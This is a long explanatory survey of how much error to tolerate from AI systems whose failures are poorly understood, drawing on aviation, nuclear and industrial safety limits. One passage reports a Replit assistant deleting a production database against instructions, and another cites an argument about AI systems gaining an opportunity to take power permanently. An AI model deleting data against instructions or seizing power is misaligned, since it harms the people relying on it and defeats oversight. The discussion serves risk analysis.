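# How much error to accept from AI systems whose failures are not fully understood

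## What an acceptable error rate is, and why unknown failures complicate it

An acceptable error rate for an AI system is the highest rate of failure, for a stated kind of harm, at which people judge its use acceptable. Engineers and regulators have set such limits for aircraft, reactors and medical devices for decades, mostly for machines whose possible breakdowns they could list. Most current AI systems are instead built by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a program's outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. Such a system can perform well on average and still occasionally fail in ways its developers did not foresee and cannot explain.

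An error limit can do harm by being too strict or too loose. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a paper on opaque models in safety-critical engineering, describes a trade-off in which too much pessimism blocks technology that would benefit society and too much optimism raises the risk of catastrophic failure. The balance also depends on the setting. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US committee report on learned software in machines that can hurt people, gives the example of the Wright brothers, who accepted far more danger in the air than anyone accepts today.

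### The basic terms

A system fails when what it does departs from correct service. *Dependability and its Threats*, a computer engineering taxonomy by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, says this can happen because the system did not meet its specification (the description of what it should do) or because the specification was inadequate. So an AI system can fail while doing exactly what its developers asked for.

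A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, such as driving past a stopped school bus. Severity is the size of the resulting harm. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Academies, the perception software kept switching its classification of the pedestrian among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the car braked late. The failure mode was unstable classification, and the severity was a death.

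Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, counted in uses, hours or miles. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure, and it means little without its unit. For example, software that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so one failure per million decisions is about one failure every 28 hours.

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, and it is the part users and bystanders bear.

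Arguments about acceptable error often confuse three rates. The error tolerance is the rate people are willing to accept. The true rate is the one that would emerge over unlimited use under the stated conditions, and nobody can observe it directly. The demonstrated rate is what the evidence supports at a stated level of confidence. Suppose a hospital tolerates one missed fracture per 1,000 scans, tests a program on 2,000 scans and finds one miss. The observed rate is 0.5 per 1,000, half the tolerance. But an estimate based on one miss is imprecise, and the trial shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 2.4 per 1,000.

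The fracture program passes if the hospital compares the average estimate with its limit, but fails if it uses the upper end of the confidence interval. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves developers the same choice when they estimate how much a model would help someone cause harm and compare that estimate with a threshold.

Any count also depends on somebody noticing the failures. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, separates evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. A wrong answer that nobody checks is also hidden, so the failure rate leaves it out.

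### The risk matrix

Risk assessors commonly set probability against consequence on a grid, the risk matrix. The version in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for American military equipment, looks like this:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
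| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Negligible" covers injuries that cause no lost workdays and losses under $100,000. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. A possible death therefore ranks at least Medium, however improbable, unless designers remove the hazard, and training and warnings don't count as removing it. An official with the right authority must accept each known risk before the department exposes anyone to it.

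The probability scale accounts for exposure by describing likelihood separately for one item and for a whole fleet. A "remote" mishap is unlikely in the life of a single item, but the department can reasonably expect one somewhere in the fleet. The fleet description is usually the relevant one for software that runs in millions of copies.

The grid works less well for the most extreme harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for the most capable AI models, notes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. An infinite severity multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs every other entry in the grid. The paper proposes reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate. That helps only if someone first puts a finite value on the harm, since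 no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm.

### Four ways to fix a tolerance

A matrix ranks risks, but people still have to decide which ranks to accept. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, place that decision in the planning stage, before anyone has identified or measured a particular risk. The decision is only partly technical. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that answering "How safe is safe enough?" requires a trade-off between risk and benefit that society accepts, and that current efforts to govern AI mostly lack one.

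The simplest tolerance is an absolute number. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces such limits to the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives one in 10,000 per year as the highest risk of death that an activity may impose on a member of the public in the wider interest of society. Commercial aviation aims far lower, at one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is a near-zero threshold, meaning a tolerance so low that no failure is expected in a long period of use. A fixed limit protects the individual regardless of what others gain. But according to HSE, it often leads assessors to assume unrealistic worst cases, which results in safety measures that cost far more than they are worth.

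A tolerance can also be based on the human benchmark, which is the error rate of people who do the same task under comparable conditions. The comparison depends heavily on those conditions. The National Academies report that a drone steered by a learned controller beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but that the human champions won easily after small changes to the track. Either result alone would have given a misleading benchmark. People and machines with equal error rates can also fail differently, because a machine may go wrong on cases that no person would find hard.

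British law has a principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine operator could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held, as HSE reports, that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it. The operator may refuse a further measure only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so a measure that cost £1.5 million per death prevented would fail a simple comparison of cost and benefit but might still be compulsory under ALARP.

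The remaining method compares the total benefits and harms of a whole activity, whereas ALARP considers only the next safety measure. HSE observes that electricity kills a number of people in Britain every year but saves many more by lighting homes and running life-support machines. The objection to comparing only totals is that a large enough benefit would justify almost any risk to a few people.

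These methods can give different answers for the same system. Suppose triage software misses 8 serious cases per 1,000 patients where nurses miss 10, and a cheap second check would cut the software's misses to 4. The software beats the human benchmark but fails a fixed limit of 1 per 1,000, even with the check. Under ALARP, the software could not be used without the check. Weighing total benefits against harms may favour using it today if it also shortens the wait for treatment. HSE's own framework combines several methods. It sets a fixed limit above which an activity is normally ruled out, and below that limit it requires risk to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable.

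Developers who choose none of these still have a tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that no AI developer had explicitly stated its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. Developers set it implicitly through the safety measures they adopted, and few outsiders could work out what it was.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A 1% error rate gives about 10,000 errors over a million uses. If the errors are independent and spread over a year, about 27 occur each day, which a support team might handle. If every copy of a system shares the same fault, thousands can occur in one afternoon. These are called correlated failures, meaning failures that occur together because systems or copies share a cause. An average error rate does not reveal them.

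A small error rate per step can become a large one over a long task. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. To complete 99 of these tasks in 100, the system can fail at only about one step in 10,000. The formula assumes that one bad step ruins the task, so a system that catches and repairs its own errors does better. It also assumes that steps fail independently. If a shared cause instead spoils every step in one task out of 100 and leaves the other tasks alone, the success rate is 99% both per step and per task.

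Accuracy also adds together two kinds of error that rarely cost the same. Take 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease, and three ways of screening them:

| Screening method | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone healthy | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Find 90% of cases, flag 5% of healthy people | 10 | 495 | 95.0% |
| Find 99% of cases, flag 20% of healthy people | 1 | 1,980 | 80.2% |

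Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the most accurate method is useless and the least accurate misses almost nobody. Moving the threshold at which a program raises an alarm trades missed cases for false alarms, and reducing both requires a better program. Anyone setting a tolerance therefore has to specify which kind of error it limits. The National Academies similarly argue that, in driving, the permitted error rate should be much lower in scenarios that lead to much worse harm.

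Two systems with the same accuracy can also differ in how predictable their failures are and how much harm they do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in other software. If an agent always fails on the same 10 tasks out of 100, people can do those 10 themselves. An agent with a 10% chance of failing on any task has the same success rate, but its work needs checking every time. A success rate also counts a formatting slip the same as a deleted file. Some failures are serious, as when an assistant made by the company Replit deleted a production database against instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability average, where safe behaviour 99% of the time could hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

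### What "not fully understood" covers

Engineers know how an AI system's training algorithm works and what every arithmetic operation in the finished model does, but they don't fully understand the system's failures.

One missing item is a complete specification. For ordinary software, engineers write down what each component must do and test the component against that description. A learned component's specification is its training data, and the National Academies point out that no data set can hold every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. It is unclear how engineers could write formal rules instead, for example to define when an image contains a car.

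Inspecting the finished model does not fill the gap. Researchers can see that a large network extracts useful features from an image, but they struggle to determine what those features are, and the National Academies judge it impossible to find holes in a model's coverage by examining its internals. One program that distinguished bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background, so it would have scored well on any test in which the bears stood in snow.

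There is also no complete list of failure modes. Roads and hospitals are what engineers call open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or disease keep appearing. Developers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but a network tends to learn only the features its training task required, so the detector may miss inputs that are new in other respects. The detector is also hard to train, because once developers have collected examples of unfamiliar inputs, they will usually want to train the network on them, which makes them familiar.

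Finally, tests sample only part of a system's operating domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. The cases a system handles in use may differ from those it was trained or tested on, a problem called distribution shift. Models trained on scans from particular MRI machines lose accuracy on scans from others, and a system trained at a university hospital may do worse among military veterans or rural patients. Developers can estimate how well a detector handles unfamiliar cases by holding back some unusual ones for testing, but the estimate is valid only if those cases resemble future surprises, which, as the National Academies concede, nobody can check before deployment.

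These gaps leave two kinds of doubt. A developer may know that fog makes a car misread signs without knowing how often. HSE calls this uncertainty. When it comes from sparse data, the developer can deal with it in the usual way, by driving the car in fog, counting the misreadings and putting confidence limits on the result. HSE uses "ignorance" only for factors that nobody is aware of. If nobody has thought of a failure, no one can enter it in a risk matrix or design a test for it.

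If test cases resemble real use and somebody checks the outcomes, an overall count includes every failure that occurs, even those nobody predicted. But the count misses kinds of failure too rare to have appeared, and those may be the severe ones. HSE recommends countering ignorance by involving people from many disciplines and showing the reasoning to outsiders early. The Department of Defense expects that, after release, mishap reports and user feedback may still reveal new hazards or show that a known one is more or less dangerous than previously thought, and it requires officials to accept the risk again once it has been revised. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it accepts that a persistent lack of evidence after a thorough and appropriate search may suggest there is none.

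## Error limits in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries

Several hazardous industries publish numerical limits on failure. Regulators mostly set these limits by starting from a rate of accidents or deaths that people already tolerated, choosing a lower one, and sometimes dividing it among the possible causes. Engineers then developed methods to calculate whether a design met the limit. These methods work well for valves and rudders but much less well for software.

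### Aircraft

US and European rules for large airliners require each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", with a limit of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as loss of pitch control, and many different breakdowns can cause the same one. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

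The figure goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Britain's aviation authority judged in the 1960s that a severe accident happened about once per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents, so it wanted all such hazards together to cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this proved onerous. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

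10⁻⁶ per hour × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The 100 was a convenience, and with 1,000 conditions the limit would have been 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA has kept the value because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It applies a sliding scale to less severe conditions:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
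| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

Each of these figures limits a single failure condition and is not a target for the overall accident rate. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. One catastrophic condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring, but 100 of them would produce about nine disasters. The FAA's verbal definition of an extremely improbable condition is stricter, because it covers only conditions that nobody should expect to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. The numerical limit is consistent with that definition only if there are few such conditions or most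 of them fall well below the limit.

The circular also limits reliance on calculated probabilities. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, unless the FAA agrees that the failure is physically implausible or that it matters only in extremely rare conditions. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. For some equipment, the FAA does not use probabilities at all. Evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios for calculating the risk from faulty escape equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. These requirements are a useful precedent for AI systems whose failures nobody can list.

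### Nuclear plants

British nuclear regulation starts from the risk to one person. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE revised its response in 1992 (HSE, 1992). It set the highest tolerable risk of death for a worker at one in 1,000 a year because, as the consultancy Risktec explains, high-risk groups already faced about that much. The limit for members of the public is one in 10,000 a year. HSE considers a risk below one in a million a year broadly acceptable for both workers and the public.

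*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), draft guidance for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses the same boundaries. An old plant whose risk is above the upper boundary may keep running if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Below the lower boundary, inspectors should stop asking for improvements if the risk estimate is credible. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, the boundaries for a whole site are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million a year.

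ONR wants operators to compare realistic estimates with these levels, because the framework came from actual industrial records. It also warns them against justifying a dangerous period by averaging the risk over a longer one. In a consultation paper, ONR (2026) proposes to replace the term "numerical targets" with "risk indicators" and to raise the level of routine off-site radiation below which inspectors are no longer concerned from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. It plans to publish the final text by the end of 2026 and to update the framework once a government panel on tolerable nuclear risk has reported.

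The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a relative standard in 1986, under which accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of sudden accidental death. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the allowance was about 5 in 10 million. Because this added risk is hard to check at a reactor, engineers use easier measures, including the frequency of damage to the reactor core, for which the NRC has a subsidiary goal of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and of a large early release of radiation, at one in 100,000 a year. The industry research institute EPRI finds significant margins between these thresholds and the NRC's health goals, so a plant that only just meets the thresholds may pose much less risk to its neighbours than the goals permit.

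The NRC told its staff to use the goals generically, not to decide on specific licences. The goals also apply to the mean of an uncertain estimate, and the NRC (1999) notes that analysts must consider whether their model is correct and complete as well as whether its inputs are accurate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that plant risk assessments covered only damage to the core, although spent fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. Some later assessments include fuel damage in the pools. When an assessment omits a hazard, it in effect counts that hazard's risk as zero, and the calculated total looks just as precise.

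At least five commercial power reactors have had severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which gives about one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years. This rough historical rate is worse than the American goal, although the reactors varied greatly in design and few of them were under American regulation. The three Fukushima cores also melted in the same accident, after one tsunami disabled backup power for several reactors.

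### Factories and spacecraft

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets the limit for a protective function by asking how much it has to reduce a risk. Suppose pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a rupture once in 20,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands. That puts it in the third of four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

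| Level | Failures per demand, if the system rarely has to act | Dangerous failures per hour, if it acts often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The standard does not allow anyone to claim a failure rate for a single system below the bottom of the SIL 4 range. A company that needs more protection has to add another safeguard. Setting limits this way suits AI better than a universal number would, because the same program may have to meet SIL 3 in one plant but need very little reliability in another, where other safeguards provide most of the protection.

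NASA accepts far more risk in its commercial crew programme, under which private companies fly astronauts to the International Space Station. It set the highest acceptable probability of losing a crew at 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. The space shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the limit requires a fourfold improvement on that record. The limit is millions of times higher than the one for airliners, but it applies to a whole mission rather than an hour. Spread over 210 days, it is about 7 in 10 million per hour, and it covers all causes of death together. The comparable aviation figure is the Concorde-era rate of one severe accident per million hours from all causes. The hourly figure for NASA is an average, and launch and return are much more dangerous than most hours in orbit. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived,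 misunderstood and misapplied* that even practitioners often misuse the British risk limits.

A very low estimate of risk means little without a sound calculation behind it. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The shuttle's eventual loss rate was close to the engineers' figure.

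### How engineers reach one in a billion

Nobody can test an aircraft long enough to observe a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ directly, as the section on testing explains, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts, which fail much more often. Engineers understand how pumps and bearings wear out, and they measure the failure rates from thousands of identical parts in service. In a large fleet, a part that fails once in 100,000 hours fails often enough to provide plenty of data.

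Engineers combine these rates in a fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. They add the probabilities of two rare events if either could cause the failure, and multiply them if both are needed. In one of the FAA's examples, a component fails once per 100,000 flight hours and its backup has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being already broken. Multiplying these gives a combined failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, although neither part is nearly that reliable on its own.

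A backup part can be broken for weeks without anyone knowing. In its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations allowed an aircraft to enter service with a hidden failure that could combine with one more to cause a catastrophe. Its new guidance generally limits the chance that such a hidden failure is present to 1 in 1,000. If a part fails once in 250,000 hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is broken is 4 in 1,000. The FAA rejects an example of this kind even though the pair of failures meets the 10⁻⁹ limit. Checking the part every 250 hours would reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000, which meets the limit for hidden failures.

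Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, the probability is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Manufacturers therefore look for shared causes, such as a burst tyre that cuts two hydraulic lines, a maintenance error repeated on both engines, or an error in a specification used for two computers.

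Nuclear regulators rely less on any single calculation. The NRC uses defence in depth, a series of successive protective measures, specifically to deal with uncertainty. ONR describes five levels, from sound design through alarms, automatic protection and accident management to emergency response outside the site. Each level should work even if the one before it fails. Where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, ONR's inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself, for example by asking an operator to reduce the amount of dangerous material on site.

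Accident investigations help correct for what safety calculations leave out. The FAA's 2024 rule responds to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. After a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, the board asked for reliably redundant rudder controls. After a worn screw in the tail caused an Alaska Airlines jet to crash in 2000, it asked the FAA to make manufacturers deal fully with failures caused by wear. After battery failures on the Boeing 787, it asked for better justification of the assumptions behind new technology. The rudder recommendation dates from 1999, so the change to the general rule took 25 years, but aircraft designs stay in use long enough for such slow changes to be useful.

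### Why software has no measured failure rate

Software does not wear out, but a faulty program will fail whenever a certain combination of inputs and internal state occurs, and every aircraft with the same program has the same fault. The FAA accepts that testing every combination may be impossible or impractical for complex systems, so it lets manufacturers use development assurance instead, which means controlling how people specify, write and check a system so that few errors remain. The required rigour rises with the harm a malfunction could cause.

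The usual guide for airborne software is DO-178, published by the American standards body RTCA. Its current version, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and for many objectives someone other than the author must do the checking. If the code acts only when two conditions hold, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. This work produces a large body of evidence about the software but no estimate of its failure rate. IEC 61508 treats software in much the same way, listing recommended techniques for each SIL.

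So the 10⁻⁹ limit applies to software only indirectly. Regulators accept Level A software in functions whose failure would be catastrophic, without any measurement of how often the software fails. The main evidence that this works is the service record. Safety engineers often say that no airliner has crashed because software certified in this way failed, and the claim seems to be true in a narrow sense.

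Software faults have caused close calls. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth pitched up and lost speed after its software began using an accelerometer that had broken four years earlier. In 2008 an Airbus A330 over Western Australia dived twice, injuring more than 100 people, because its flight control computers mishandled a burst of false data from one unit. The pilots recovered in both cases. The good safety record therefore reflects trained crews and backup systems as well as software, and it is hard to say how much of it is due to DO-178.

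### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes are the hardest test of the claim. Boeing added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft's angle to the airflow was too steep. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

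The code did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous. Investigators did not find that the code had departed from its requirements. Under the broader definition of software failure in the previous section, which includes failures from an inadequate specification, certified software has brought down at least one airliner. Anyone who counts only departures from requirements as software failures can still say that this has never happened.

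Before anyone wrote the MCAS software for the 737 MAX, Boeing classed its unintended activation in normal flight as "major", because it wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The rule that no single failure may cause a given condition applies only to catastrophic conditions, so a single sensor seemed acceptable. In the two crashes, the crews faced several alarms at once, and MCAS kept reactivating after they countered it. Under a different assumption about the pilots, the design would have needed at least a second sensor. Boeing's fix compares two sensors, lets MCAS act only once per event and limits how far it can move the tail.

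In this case, the FAA also tolerated more risk in practice than its official limit allowed. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, and the 2024 circular implements that instruction. The FAA now asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can act on it in time. It still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error, so assumptions about crew response, which were among those that failed on the 737 MAX, still rest on judgement.

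### What carries over to a neural network

The most sceptical engineers reject the tools above for AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that fault trees and similar methods assume random hardware failures at known rates, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and can be removed only by changing it. On this view, measuring a failure rate for a neural network (the kind of learned program behind most current AI) is not technically feasible and would not help anyone find the design problem.

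Khlaaf is right that a network has no equivalent of wear, but its systematic failures can still have a rate, because the situations that trigger them occur more or less at random. A network that misreads every snow-covered stop sign will fail in proportion to how many it encounters. An engineer can measure that rate and put it in a fault tree, as long as the conditions of use stay the same. A car that relies on this network will misread signs more often in Norway than in Arizona, and the difference will be much larger than a change of location would normally make to the failure rate of a mechanical part.

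Aviation's practice of listing harms carries over well to AI systems with a definite job. Aircraft engineers begin with what a function could do wrong, and the FAA notes that failure conditions at this level do not depend on how the function is built. A list for an automatic braking system would include braking too late and braking without cause, whether the system used a neural network or a simple radar. But developers have no similar list of what causes a neural network to fail. They could therefore give the whole function a share of the acceptable risk, but they could not divide that share among the network's internal faults in the way the Concorde method divided acceptable risk among 100 failure conditions.

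Risk is harder to evaluate for general-purpose models, which have no single defined use. Khlaaf considers it intractable without a defined operating domain, because the models have so many possible applications. She proposes defining the domain and then writing safety requirements for it. One of her examples forbids an automated car from crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or turn harder than a set amount. People can check whether the car meets such a requirement without understanding the network.

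Redundancy works for AI systems only if the backup is different from the system it backs up. Two copies of a network will make the same mistake on the same input, and two networks trained on similar data may often do the same. A speed limiter, a separate radar or a person with time to intervene can give more protection. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and a simple monitor misses one such error in 1,000. The combined rate is one in a million hours, but only if the cases where the network fails are no harder than usual for the monitor. Defence in depth is probably the most useful idea to take from nuclear power, because it can work without any explanation of why the network failed.

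DO-178 transfers less well to neural networks. Developers who follow it trace each requirement to particular lines of code, but no line or group of numbers in a network corresponds to "recognise a pedestrian". Code coverage tests also lose most of their value, because a simple image network performs largely the same arithmetic on every picture. A single picture can exercise nearly all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it handles the next one. Careful records, independent review and control over changes are still worthwhile, but they provide weaker evidence when nobody can inspect the finished logic. Medical regulators already accept some products on trial results without a known mechanism, as discussed in the section on arguments for accepting more error.

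A popular AI system can accumulate more service experience in a week than an aircraft type does in years, and its developer may be able to log all of it. But AI developers replace or retrain their systems far more often than aircraft makers modify theirs, and each change makes the old record a less reliable guide to the new system. The FAA expects aircraft makers to assess how any modification affects the existing safety assessment. This is difficult to do for a retrained network because a small change in the training data can alter its behaviour in situations nobody thought to check. Investigators of an AI accident may likewise establish what the network got wrong without learning which other situations would produce the same error.

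Supporters of the analogy do not need all of it to hold. Ziosi and colleagues note that system safety and reliability engineering are still used comparatively little for the most capable general-purpose models, and point to two 2025 proposals that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. Khlaaf's alternative, basing AI risk assessments on the US military's system safety standard, comes from the same engineering tradition. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which tools to borrow. There is a reasonable case for limiting where a system may operate, adding independent safeguards and scrutinising its requirements, but not for applying an error limit of 10⁻⁹ to a neural network unless something outside the network supplies most of the protection.

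## Arguments for requiring near-zero error

Aviation can set a limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours partly because engineers understand how the parts of an aircraft fail. Several writers on AI want limits at least as strict because nobody fully understands how AI systems fail, so nobody knows how bad the next failure will be. They rely on five main arguments. Some of these support requiring a very low failure rate, while others support different safeguards, such as a backup or a limit on what the system can do.

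### Some harms cannot be undone

People have made most technologies safe by trial and error, which works only if they survive the errors and can repair the damage. If an AI system could do irreversible harm, and developers could learn to prevent that harm only by risking it, the system would have to work the first time. Its chance of failure would therefore have to be close to zero before anyone used it.

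*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) compares a spacecraft component with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly anything a capable person can. Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built a component for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test it there, but it worked the first time. They knew exactly what it had to do and in what conditions, and they had checked detailed models of its behaviour against laboratory tests. Byrnes argues that nobody can write a comparable specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.

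Byrnes argues that no safe test reproduces a world in which millions of AI systems have a real opportunity to take power permanently. This answers the objection that AI improves gradually, so developers can make their mistakes on weaker systems. Byrnes compares the problem to fearing that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, where it does not help to test a bomb a tenth as powerful and then one twice that size. The argument is persuasive for systems that might get such an opportunity, but it has little bearing on software that reads X-rays.

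Irreversibility alone is also not enough to justify requiring near-zero error. Every death is irreversible, yet Americans accept roughly one death per 100 million miles of driving. The argument needs a further premise about the size of the harm. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price estimates that there are 100,000 commercial flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. With eight billion people alive, a one in 10 million risk of killing everyone still amounts to 800 expected deaths. The comparison is also loose, because Price takes a risk per flight and applies it to the future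 of a technology.

Price's principle faces an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count whenever the imagined harm is large enough, anyone can block any action by describing a big enough disaster. Price considers this objection reasonable but irrelevant to AI, because worried researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on those researchers being at least roughly right.

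### Copies of a model share their faults

Cars that run the same software are prone to failing together, unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes at different times. One software fault can therefore cause a disaster that no single driver could. On this argument, developers should make such a fault far less likely than an ordinary human error.

The safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. They also count the distribution of updates as a source of risk, citing a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

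A made-up fleet of driverless cars shows how much a shared fault can matter. In ordinary use the fleet saves 5 lives a year compared with human drivers. Each year there is also a 1% chance that a common fault kills 1,000 people, which adds 10 expected deaths. The fleet's overall expected effect is therefore 5 more deaths a year. The result depends almost entirely on the 1%:

| Yearly chance of the common fault | Expected deaths from it per year | Expected overall effect per year |
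|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 4 lives saved |
| 0.5% | 5 | None |
| 1% | 10 | 5 more deaths |
| 2% | 20 | 15 more deaths |

Nobody has measured this probability for any real fleet, and a fleet's safety record would be little help in estimating it. Even if the probability were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of no disaster in the first ten years, and the company could then truthfully report that its cars had saved about 50 lives. To show with 95% confidence that the probability was below the break-even point of 0.5% a year, the company would need about 600 years without the disaster, assuming that nothing else changed. The section on testing explains this kind of calculation.

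However, a fault shared by many copies of a system does not by itself increase the expected number of deaths. A thousand deaths in one day count the same as a thousand spread over a year, unless society has a reason to treat large disasters as worse. Sharing does make the expected number much harder to estimate, because a million cars with the same software do not provide a million independent tests of it. It also makes some faults easier to fix, since one correction can repair every copy.

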